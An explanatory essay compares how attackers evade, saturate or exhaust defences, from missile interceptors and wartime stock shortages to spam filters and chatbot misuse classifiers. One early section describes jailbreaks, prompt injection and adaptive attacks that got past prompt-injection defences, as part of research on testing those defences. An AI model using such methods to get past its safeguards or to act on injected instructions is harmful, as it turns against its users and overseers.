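# How attackers saturate or evade known defences, from missile interceptors to AI misuse classifiers

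## What attackers do once they know the defence

Many defences work by sorting. Radar crews distinguish warheads from other objects in the sky, mail filters separate spam from legitimate mail, and chatbot companies screen requests for help with weapons or fraud. Attackers can study how a defence sorts and look for ways past it. When a defence stays in place long enough, somebody finds its weaknesses, and later attacks differ from the ones its builders prepared for. Military planners, computer security engineers and machine-learning researchers have all worked on this problem, using different terms for the same few ideas.

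Attackers get past a defence in three main ways. Evasion means changing an attack so that the defence treats it as harmless, as when a seventeen-year-old shows a doorman an older cousin's identity card. Saturation means sending more at once than the defence can process, as when two hundred people run at a gate and its two stewards stop only a handful. Exhaustion means using up the defender's stock, money or staff over time. For example, a burglar might set off a shop's alarm every night until the owner stops driving over to check, even though the alarm still works.

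Each problem needs a different remedy. Recognising faces better would help the doorman but not the stewards, who already know that the people running past them have no tickets. The stewards need more staff. The shopkeeper needs a cheaper way to check, because exhaustion depends on what each side has to spend. Military analysts measure this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is the attacker's cost of getting one more attack through divided by the defender's cost of offsetting it. Evasion and saturation both increase leakage, the share of attacks that get through.

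Attackers can evade a defence with simple techniques. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake web pages that trick people into handing over passwords). Researchers went through 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation software. The detector passes its uncertain cases to human analysts, so an attacker could presumably also swamp the analysts with doubtful pages. One campaign can mix all three methods.

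### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Builders usually start with a static test, in which they run attacks that people have already used and count how many get through. An adaptive attack, which somebody designs or adjusts with knowledge of the particular defence, can give a very different result. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing classifiers, the programs that assign an input to a class such as "harmful" or "harmless". It explains that researchers tuned existing attacks against the defences available at the time, so these attacks may fail against a new defence simply because nobody has adjusted them. The guide calls resistance to such attacks necessary but not sufficient, and asks builders to try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

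Research on language models has revived the older habit. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers now commonly test chatbot defences on fixed collections of prompts that once worked against some earlier model. These prompts are either jailbreaks, which make a model give help it was built to refuse, or prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes.

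*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares prompt injection defences on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, first with fixed attack strings and then with attackers who see the outcome of each attempt and revise. Defences with low attack success rates on the fixed strings let through up to 50% of the adaptive attacks. That figure should not be read as typical, because the test used one small model and each figure is the highest rate that any attack in the set reached. The highest rate still matters because a real attacker can also choose the attack that works best.

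A tester still may not assume an all-powerful attacker. A threat model states what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Without one, a claim of security is hard to refute. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks must stay within the threat model too. If a defence claims only to withstand small changes to an image, an attack that beats it with a large change is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

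How much computation the attacker should be allowed is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues allow a large amount because they ask whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues similarly about image classifiers, saying that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, the slower one is no more robust. This is hard to dispute for differences of that size, but it applies less well to an operator who only needs to make misuse take more effort than it is worth. For that operator, a thousandfold increase in the attacker's effort would be a real gain.

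### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole design and holds a copy of the system, including the numbers a classifier learned in training. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its learned numbers.

If the system returns a score, the attacker can tell after every change whether it helped. If it returns only a decision, blocked or passed, the search is slower but still possible. NIST reports that recent black-box methods can fool classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, work out attacks on it with full access, and then try them on the real target, where they often work too. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who know nothing, not even that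 a defence exists, and regard withstanding them as a bare minimum.

Security engineers go further and assume that the attacker knows the design. The rule comes from an 1883 article on military ciphers by August Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists the article's six requirements, the most famous of which is that the enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Only the key, the short secret that two correspondents share, has to stay hidden. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". Many people use a cipher system, so sooner or later one of them loses or sells a copy, and an army can replace a key in minutes but a whole system only at great expense. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who drew up design principles for computer security in 1975, added that an open design lets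 many reviewers look for faults without endangering the system. *Friday Star Wars* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) reprints the passage.

Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, highlight an often forgotten requirement from the 1883 list, that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will. Carlini and colleagues apply the same requirement to any secret in a machine-learning defence, and add that an attacker should not be able to extract the secret by sending queries. If a defender adds the same set of random numbers to every output, an attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can recover the secret by subtraction. Using new random numbers for each input meets both requirements. A trained classifier, though, has no obvious equivalent of a key. Its weaknesses lie in what it learned, and retraining it takes much more work than changing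 a password.

Secrecy helps a defence until attackers learn how to avoid it. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser falls in, but later ones have heard about the pit and walk round it. The defender can recover some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks, so that trespassers don't know where they are. A hidden camera can stay secret through repeated attacks, because a trespasser can come and go without ever learning where it is.

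Swire observed in a later article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, that attackers can easily and repeatedly probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms, and that secrecy protects these less well than it protects a military base. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore best read as a rule for design and testing that does not require defenders to publish where their cameras are.

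### Thresholds, false alarms and rare attacks

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the input or raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A ROC curve plots these two rates against each other for every possible threshold. The operator can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but needs a better classifier to get a better curve. A claim to catch 99% of attacks therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

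Even a false positive rate that looks tiny can be too high when attacks are rare. If a service receives one million requests, ten of them malicious, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also catches all ten malicious requests, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. People who hear "0.1%" tend to overlook how rare attacks are and expect almost every alarm to be right, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

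In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be genuine on a small computer network. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins, each touching ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms are genuine. If detection falls to 70%, the genuine share only drops to 58%, but if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, it drops to about 2%. In this range, the genuine share depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate, so effort spent on catching the last few attacks does little for the person who reads the alarms.

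That person is also a weak point. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tackle the alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and will respond less carefully to a real one. This is another form of exhaustion, in which the defender runs out of attention. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how operators face a dilemma, because acting on every alarm costs too much and ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless.

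A classifier can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the example of the million requests, it cuts the pile to about 1,010 and raises the share of malicious requests from one in 100,000 to one in 100. A second, slower check on that pile may be practical. If the system blocks automatically with no second check, however, it refuses 1,000 innocent users for every ten attackers. The high share of false alarms also depends on attacks being rare, which is not the case everywhere. Spam is common enough that most of the emails a filter flags can be spam, and its operator worries instead about losing an important message.

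### Many attempts and several layers

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Against a defence that lets through one attempt in a thousand, that chance is about 10% after a hundred attempts, about 63% after a thousand, and over 99% after five thousand.

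The same formula shows why random testing misses rare faults. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Those odds don't apply to an attacker who searches for the failure deliberately.

The formula is only a starting point because it assumes that p stays fixed and that the attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker breaks both assumptions by using each refusal to work out what to change. The formula can also overestimate the attacker's chances. An average failure rate of 0.1% may combine a few requests on which the defence fails one time in ten with many on which it never fails, however often the attacker tries them. The number of attempts, n, also varies enormously between cases. Each extra missile costs money, whereas anyone can reword a sentence without limit, so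 n then depends mainly on how soon the operator notices and closes the account.

Defenders usually respond to leakage by adding a second layer. Suppose two layers each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second stops 90% of what the first let through, and total leakage is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on the same inputs, the second stops nothing that the first missed, and leakage stays at 10%. In general, total leakage is the first layer's leakage multiplied by the share of missed attacks that also get past the second. If half of them do, total leakage is 5%.

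There are good reasons to expect shared failures. Two interceptors aimed by the same radar will both miss if the radar crew has picked the wrong object. Carlini and colleagues note that an input that fools one classifier will often fool another, even one built separately with a different architecture and different training data. NIST cites research which found that different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes. Swire suggests using several pits instead of one, which works against a trespasser who does not know where they are, but a trespasser who prods the ground ahead with a stick will find them all because they have the same thin cover.

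An adaptive attacker makes the overlap worse by looking for inputs that pass both layers and sending only those. A tester who measures each layer separately on old attacks and multiplies the results will estimate that 1% of attacks get through. The true figure for this attacker may be close to 10%, and 10% is the ceiling only if each layer on its own still stops 90% of what the attacker now sends.

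## Ballistic missile defence and the cost of one more warhead

The formula for repeated attempts works for defenders too. When a missile defence crew fires several interceptors at one incoming warhead, only one has to hit. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses this to estimate how well American interceptors would have to perform to stop a whole attack. The model leaves out cost, but it gives the number of interceptors needed for each extra warhead, which can be used to calculate the cost.

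A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of its flight. On the way from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and drops through the atmosphere in under a minute. These figures come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025). The only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from such missiles tries to hit the warhead while it coasts. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a kill vehicle, a craft less than two metres long that steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by collision.

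### How many interceptors an attack demands

Suppose that each interceptor has a probability k of destroying its target and that misses are independent. By the formula for repeated attempts, a crew that fires m interceptors at one warhead destroys it with probability 1 − (1 − k)^m. To stop an attack of W warheads the crew has to succeed W times over, so the chance that nothing gets through is

(1 − (1 − k)^m)^W

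Wilkening insists that nothing gets through because he has nuclear, biological and chemical warheads in mind. For 20 warheads and k = 0.7, his formula gives these results:

| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors in all | Chance of stopping a given warhead | Chance of stopping all 20 | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70% | under 0.1% | 6 |
| 2 | 40 | 91% | 15% | 1.8 |
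| 3 | 60 | 97% | 58% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 99% | 85% | 0.2 |

Two interceptors per warhead stop 91% of incoming warheads, which would be a respectable defence against conventional explosives. In an attack with 20 nuclear warheads, however, the same defence would let at least one through 85% of the time. Raising the chance of stopping all 20 to 85% takes 80 interceptors, or four per warhead. Going much beyond four is difficult even for a defender with a large stock, because the system has to track every interceptor in flight and a kill vehicle may mistake an earlier one for the target. Wilkening treats four as a reasonable upper limit.

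The result depends heavily on k, which nobody knows before a war. Wilkening chose 0.7 arbitrarily, at a time when designers hoped for 0.80 to 0.85. Early claims after the 1991 Gulf War were that the American Patriot system had stopped 96% of Iraqi missiles, but Wilkening puts the kill probability of a single Patriot interceptor in that war at 0.09 to 0.25, and possibly lower. The Iraqis had not tried to evade the system, but their missiles were so badly made that they shed fragments and swerved on the way down. At k = 0.25, a crew would need 17 interceptors per warhead, 340 in all, to get back to an 85% chance of stopping all 20 warheads.

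The assumption that interceptors fail independently is even bigger. If the radar never finds a warhead, or a computer classifies it as harmless, all four interceptors assigned to it fail together. Wilkening allows for this by multiplying each warhead's kill probability by P, the probability that no such shared failure happens. With P at 0.99, the chance of stopping all 20 warheads with 80 interceptors falls from 85% to about 70%. More interceptors then help only a little, because even an unlimited supply cannot raise the chance above 0.99^20, or 82%. At P = 0.95, the limit is 36%. For a two-layer defence against 100 shorter-range missiles, Wilkening finds that failures common to both layers must stay below about 0.1% for his results to hold, and notes that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions.

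Firing all four interceptors at once, known as barrage fire, wastes most of them, since any one of them will probably hit. A crew with enough time can shoot, look and shoot again, firing one interceptor at each warhead and then three more at each survivor. With k = 0.7, about six of the 20 warheads survive the first shot, so the crew uses 20 + 6 × 3 = 38 interceptors on average, instead of 80, for the same protection.

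That saving is hard to achieve. The crew has to establish quickly which warheads it has destroyed, and because the second shot comes late, each site can protect only a smaller area. Wilkening estimates that covering the continental United States this way would typically take four to nine sites, whereas barrage fire could need only one. An attacker can aim all its warheads at the area one site defends, so each site needs a full stock of interceptors. Four sites with 38 each would hold 152. He concludes that shoot-look-shoot offers no clear advantage for a thin national defence.

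An attacker needs launchers as well as missiles to concentrate an attack, so a limited number of launchers reduces how many interceptors the defender needs. Wilkening considers a North Korean arsenal of 100 missiles aimed at Japan, with four defending sites and four interceptors per missile. An attack spread evenly across the sites would require 400 interceptors. Stocking every site to face all 100 missiles would require 1,600. If North Korea could launch only a tenth of its missiles in a day, and the defender could restock a site overnight, 520 would be enough to prevent the attacker from overwhelming any one site.

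### Decoys and the attacker's second move

Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon that weighs almost nothing can travel alongside a heavy warhead as a decoy. If the attacker releases five decoys with each of 20 warheads and the defender cannot tell them apart, there are 120 targets. At four interceptors per target, the defender needs 480 interceptors instead of 80. Decoys also reduce the benefit of shoot-look-shoot, in which the crew fires again only at targets that survive the first shot. In one illustration, Wilkening assumes that an interceptor is only a third as likely to destroy a decoy as a warhead. Most decoys would then survive the first shot and draw further fire, and the crew would need about 360 interceptors even if it divided its shots in the best way.

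Engineers call telling warheads from decoys "discrimination". It works as a classifier with a threshold. Suppose the sensors recognise 99% of the warheads and mistake 30% of the decoys for warheads. The crew then faces about 50 apparent warheads instead of 120 and needs about 200 interceptors. But no interceptors are fired at the missed 1% of warheads, a shared failure that caps the chance of stopping every warhead at 82%. Lowering the threshold would catch more warheads, but the sensors would also mistake more decoys for warheads.

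Making a decoy that passes for a warhead takes skill. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) describes an easier method called anti-simulation, in which the attacker disguises the warhead as a decoy. If the warhead is inside a metal-coated balloon released among many empty ones, radar can't distinguish its balloon from the others. The attacker can also make every balloon look different, so that the defender can't find the warhead by looking for the one balloon that differs from the rest.

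Each of the other countermeasures worsens one of the quantities in Wilkening's model for the defender. A missile that carries several warheads raises the number of targets, as decoys do. Concealment lowers P, because the sensors may notice a warhead too late or not at all if it reflects less radar energy or gives off less heat. Jamming or destroying the radars also lowers P, and a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could blind them over a wide area. A warhead that manoeuvres lowers k, since the kill vehicle has to hit it directly and has little time to correct its course.

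The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, brought together Sessler and colleagues, who were physicists and engineers, to assess a planned American missile defence system. The group concluded that any country able to build a long-range missile could also defeat the system, mainly because the attacker can move second. The defender has to choose its radars and interceptors years before they enter service, and much of the design becomes public, so the attacker can wait and fit its countermeasures to what the defender has built. Even learning the attacker's plan does not always help the defender. American engineers in the 1960s regarded some of their own countermeasures as "spy-proof", meaning that the Soviet Union could not stop them even if it knew everything about them.

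Time also favours the attacker, because a missile attack on the United States would probably be over within hours or days, and the defence would have to beat unfamiliar countermeasures the first time it met them. The defender's task is also technically harder, since it must find and hit an object a few metres long at a closing speed of roughly ten kilometres a second, while the attacker carries out a fixed plan at a moment of its own choosing. The defender also needs a much higher success rate than the attacker, because even a quarter of the nuclear warheads would do terrible damage if they arrived.

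This is a strong argument about what attackers could do, but Sessler and colleagues had little direct evidence of what countries such as North Korea were actually doing. They reasoned from physics and published designs, although they could cite a 1999 American intelligence estimate that such countries could develop countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. Wilkening was less certain of the outcome. He agreed that the attacker often has the last move, but pointed out that the United States and Britain had needed years to develop countermeasures they trusted against Moscow's fairly unsophisticated radars. He thought a rich defender that kept testing its own system with red teams might stay ahead of North Korea or Iran, though he did not expect this to work against Russia or China.

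### Nitze's test

The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker spends to add a warhead with what the defender spends to counter it. If the defender needs four interceptors per warhead, the ratio is the price of the warhead divided by the price of the four interceptors. If the ratio is above one, the attacker spends more than the defender on each further step and has a reason to stop. If it is below one, the attacker can keep adding missiles until the defender can no longer afford to respond.

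Prices from the American Physical Society allow a rough estimate. An interceptor in the present American system costs about $70 million, and an attacker could add a long-range missile for about $20 million. If the defender needs four more interceptors for the new warhead, they cost $280 million, or $14 for each dollar the attacker spends. If the warhead travels with five good decoys, the defender needs 24 more interceptors, which cost nearly $1.7 billion. The $20 million figure is based on the cost of an American Minuteman missile. A North Korean missile may cost more or less, but it would have to cost 14 times as much to close even the smaller gap. The estimate favours the defender in one respect, because it counts only the extra interceptors and leaves out the radars and command centres.

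American planners first acted on this logic as attackers. In the 1960s they expected the Soviet Union to build a missile defence, so they developed missiles that could each send several warheads to separate targets. Sessler and colleagues attribute the American arsenal of their day, with three to ten warheads per missile, partly to that decision. The Soviet defence stayed small. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed both countries only limited defences, and a 1974 protocol limited the Soviet Union to 100 interceptors around Moscow. The United States then apparently chose not to deploy several further countermeasures it had developed for its submarine missiles. This supports the treaty's premise that limiting defences would slow the offensive arms race, although the extra warheads already existed by then.

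President Ronald Reagan reopened the question of missile defence in March 1983. He wanted research into whether new technology could protect the country without the threat of nuclear retaliation, an aim he restated in the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). Supporters called the programme SDI and critics called it Star Wars. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, set conditions for it in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. As the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) summarises them, a defence had to be feasible, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Time reported him saying that a vulnerable defence would itself be a tempting target. According to a press clipping in the Reagan Library (2025), the cost condition meant that overwhelming the defence must cost the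 Soviets more than maintaining it costs the United States, which requires a cost-exchange ratio (the attacker's cost divided by the defender's) above one.

The cost condition caused trouble inside the administration. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, reports that officials around Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, suspected Nitze of wanting to trade SDI away for an arms agreement. He did want an agreement, but one that would lead by stages from offensive weapons to defences. An internal memorandum published by the Office of the Historian describes an "uneasy compromise" on the condition. Its writers had deleted specific cost comparisons from the policy guidance and stressed that the condition was about more than economics. They wanted to avoid a simple comparison of an American interceptor with a Soviet warhead, but believed that dropping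 the condition altogether would severely damage SDI politically.

Embarrassment about the numbers may explain some of this, but the simple comparison can also mislead. An interceptor that destroys a missile before it releases ten warheads does the work of at least ten later interceptors, so its cost should be compared with that of the whole missile. The condition survived, at least in writing. A paper attached to a later Reagan order, *National Security Decision Directive 261*, still lists military effectiveness, survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin as tests for the technologies that SDI produced.

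### The case for a defence that loses on cost

Supporters of SDI also disputed the numbers. One Soviet source had claimed that countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2% of what the defence cost. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in its 1985 paper *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* that most of the countermeasures under discussion would cost more and probably work less well than SDI's critics supposed. It added that technology, doctrine and therefore costs change, so an unfavourable cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose the programme. This is a fair warning against treating a ratio as permanent, but it doesn't establish which way the ratio will move, and attackers' costs fall too.

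A defender may also be right to spend more than the attacker on every exchange, just as a homeowner will pay more for a lock than a crowbar costs, because the value of what is protected matters more. The American Physical Society estimates that one nuclear explosion over a large American city could kill a million people, and a $280 million salvo of interceptors looks cheap by comparison. The cost ratio becomes decisive when both sides can afford to keep building. A small, poor country may run out of money first even if the ratio favours it 14 to one, and an accidental launch of one or two missiles involves no arms race. In these cases the defender needs enough interceptors for a known, limited number of warheads, and Nitze's test matters less.

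Supporters of missile defence also argue that an imperfect system deters attack by creating uncertainty. In the table above, a warhead facing two interceptors has a 9% chance of getting through, so an attacker who wants to be 85% sure of destroying one particular target has to aim 20 warheads at it. That would spoil most plans for a surprise attack on missile bases, which has to destroy nearly all of a specific set of targets. The defence does less to discourage a government that threatens cities. If that government sends the same 20 warheads at 20 different cities, it has the same 85% chance of destroying at least one, and the threat of losing any city may be enough for its purposes.

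### Interceptors in orbit and Golden Dome

Physicists at the American Physical Society looked at the easiest serious case, an attack by one North Korean long-range missile or by ten in quick succession. They judged that American systems have a low capability against even this threat and probably still will in 15 years. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defence of all kinds since 1957. The present system has 44 interceptors, enough for 11 targets at four each, so ten warheads would use up nearly all of them even without decoys.

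The interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If that record gave the true kill probability, and if all failures were independent, 40 interceptors would have about a 66% chance of stopping ten bare warheads. Newer kill vehicles may do better than the record, which covers several designs, but there are more reasons to expect worse. Testers have never tried the system against several missiles at once, and as of 2021 no test had included complex countermeasures. When testers did fly decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the defence.

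A defender can avoid the decoy problem by hitting the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The interceptor has a few minutes at most, so it must start from close by. Ships and aircraft often cannot get near enough, which is why planners have proposed putting interceptors in orbit. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so at any moment nearly all of them are out of range. The American Physical Society estimates that a defender would need at least 400 orbiting interceptors to have one in range of a single liquid-fuelled North Korean missile, if the system fired almost automatically. Simultaneous launches multiply the number needed, because interceptors on the far side of the Earth cannot help.

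| Attack | Interceptors in orbit, with no time to decide | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| Ten liquid-fuelled missiles at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuelled missiles at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuelled missiles are harder to intercept because they burn out sooner. The estimates are also optimistic, since they assume that interceptors never fail and that Alaska and the northern cities are left undefended.

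Using cost figures from a 2012 National Academies study, the physicists put the initial price of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 billion to $180 billion. They say an attacker who adds one $20 million missile to the salvo forces the defender to spend 1,000 times as much. Dividing their totals by ten gives $10 billion to $18 billion per extra missile, or 500 to 900 times as much, so their figure is rounded up, though the difference hardly matters at this scale.

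In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered Golden Dome, a national missile shield that is to include interceptors in orbit. He put its price at $175 billion that May. By the physicists' figures, an orbital layer to defend against ten liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles could use up most or all of that sum. The project was still in dispute in 2026, and much of the disagreement is about whether cheap rockets have made those figures obsolete.

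The physicists' cost estimates for orbiting interceptors are certainly too high. They report that commercial companies have cut the price of reaching low orbit by a factor of 20, and they accept that further large reductions could make the interceptors ten times cheaper or more. Their example of cheap hardware in orbit is the Starlink communications network, whose satellites were expected to cost about $3 million a tonne, including launch. If interceptors could match that price, countering each extra liquid-fuelled missile would still cost the defender about $1 billion, or 50 times what the missile costs the attacker.

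Interceptors and their launch would together have to cost about $60 a kilogram for the defender to spend no more than the attacker. Elon Musk has spoken of launching for $20 a kilogram, which would leave about $40 a kilogram for an interceptor with rocket motors and heat-seeking sensors, not much more than the price of a new car per kilogram. Against solid-fuelled missiles, the break-even price for interceptors and launch is about $9 a kilogram. Cheaper launches therefore make an orbital defence against one or two missiles much more affordable than it was in 2012, but it still falls far short of Nitze's test against an attacker who can build more.

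Golden Dome is meant to cover attacks by Russia and China as well as by smaller states. Both countries have responded to earlier American programmes. Russia has announced new weapons designed to get past American defences, including a large missile that carries many warheads and a nuclear-powered underwater drone that avoids missile defences altogether. China appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos. The American Physical Society warns that a defence against nuclear missiles is decisive only if it is nearly perfect, but that rivals start to react as soon as they expect one.

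## Interceptor shortages in the Iran and Ukraine wars

The United States has never had to intercept a nuclear missile, so calculations about long-range missile defence rely on test records and assumptions. There is much more evidence from conventional missiles, which Iran and Russia have launched by the hundred since 2025. The defenders' worst problem has been running out of interceptors. Even a rich country can run out, because factories take years to fill an order.

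In June 2025, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in a twelve-day war. Israel fired its own interceptors, and American forces reportedly fired more than 150 from THAAD, a ground-based system that hits missiles at high altitude, and about 80 SM-3s, which are launched from warships. *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites these figures from press reports.

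By its count, the United States had received 534 THAAD interceptors. The eight American batteries hold 48 each when full, or 384 in total, which leaves 150 for reloading. If two batteries fired 150 interceptors between them, they used the 96 in their launchers and 54 from the reserve. Refilling those launchers would use the remaining 96 and exhaust the reserve.

Those 150 interceptors cost about $15 million each, or some $2.3 billion in total. The Pentagon can afford that, but getting new ones was harder. According to CSIS, about 80 replacements had been funded, and the delivery schedule at the time showed no new THAAD interceptors reaching American forces before April 2027.

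### The American stock in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days. American forces defended against the missiles mostly with THAAD and Patriot, a ground-based system with a shorter range. The fighting paused on 8 April, after 39 days, and had resumed by July.

The Pentagon keeps its interceptor stocks secret. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, published in April, describes how the think tank estimates them by adding up the deliveries in Pentagon budget papers, then subtracting 5% for training and testing and the number its analysts believe the forces have fired. Uncrowned Armory's *CSIS Estimates Heavy U.S. Air Defense Expenditure in Iran Conflict* gives the April totals, and bne IntelliNews' *America's missile shield is running low just as Ukraine asks for more* (2026) gives the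 totals from a 27 July update. The April figures for remaining stocks come from subtraction.

| CSIS estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| April: stock before the war | 2,330 | 360 |
| April: fired by the ceasefire | 1,060–1,430 | 190–290 |
| April: left | 900–1,270 | 70–170 |
| July: stock before the war | 2,330 | 452 |
| July: left | 759–827 | 234–278 |

The Patriot stock fell between the two estimates because the fighting resumed. The estimate of remaining THAAD interceptors rose from April to July because CSIS raised its starting figure from 360 to 452. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* points to the probable reason for that revision. Earlier budget papers had shown no deliveries to American forces between August 2023 and April 2027, but newer ones showed some orders already arriving, apparently because the Pentagon had moved its own orders ahead of its allies'.

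The starting figure changed by 92 interceptors, about twice the width of July's range for the number left, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the ranges suggest. The Patriot figures also exclude as many as 400 missiles of an older type. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these numbers, although an American official told ABC News that they roughly matched estimated usage (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026).

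New interceptors arrive slowly. Lockheed Martin makes about 650 a year of the newest Patriot type, the PAC-3 MSE, and half of them go to other countries. According to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), American forces received 172 Patriots in fiscal year 2026 and fired more than 1,000 at Iranian weapons. In July the Army signed a contract worth up to $58.6 billion, and Lockheed plans to make 2,000 a year by the end of 2030. Mark Cancian of CSIS, quoted in Army Times (2026), said that money spent now would produce no missiles for three or four years, and that those arriving in 2026 were funded in 2023. One bottleneck is the seeker, the radar in the missile's nose. Boeing makes it and needs about seven years to triple its output, bne IntelliNews reports.

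### Ukraine's empty launchers

Iran's attacks also helped Russia, because Patriot interceptors meant for Ukraine went to American forces and Gulf states, which depend on the same production line. Russia's main ballistic missile, the Iskander-M, dives steeply at several times the speed of sound. The Ukrainian air force says Patriot is the only system it has that can stop one, according to the Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026).

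President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine shot down one of the 27 ballistic missiles that Russia fired on 1 August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. A Ukrainian official said the country had ten Patriot missiles left on 7 October, according to a *Daily Telegraph* report cited by Fakti.bg. A week later, Russian missiles hit three power plants in Kyiv and killed four people. A source told CNN that almost all the missiles got through because the crews had no interceptors to fire.

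The New Voice of Ukraine (2026) has the fullest count for the autumn, in *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. Ukraine stopped 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between the start of September and late November. Its air force does not publish how many Russia fired, so the 8% is based on an estimate of 331 over 83 days by a group of open-source researchers.

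That share may be slightly too low, because the 26 seem to leave out the Zircon, a hypersonic missile that the ministry counts separately. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists eight Zircons, and there was one more in October. Adding these nine raises the share to about 11%. The ministry's figures are also a combatant's own claims, which outsiders cannot fully check.

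The shortage of interceptors alone could explain a result this bad, even if Russia had found no new way to fool the radar. The researchers estimate that Russia was firing about 120 of these missiles a month. Zelenskyy says Ukraine received an average of 12 Patriot interceptors a month in 2026 and needed about 150. Even if crews fired only one interceptor at each missile and never missed, 12 a month would stop only one missile in ten.

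Ukraine was short of Patriots partly because they are expensive, but also because some that its allies had paid for never came. *Allies fund them, Hegseth hasn't signed* (Vivdych, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that by early December about 40 had been waiting since August for approval from Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that every PAC-3 the allies had paid for through NATO's purchasing scheme had reached Ukraine, but the same sources said this was true only of the approved ones. The Financial Times put the figure at about 60. The two totals are probably consistent, since the delivery schedule in UA.News' *Ukraine Receives Only 12 Patriot Missiles a Month, According to The Independent* adds up to 40 PAC-3s and about 20 older missiles for September to December.

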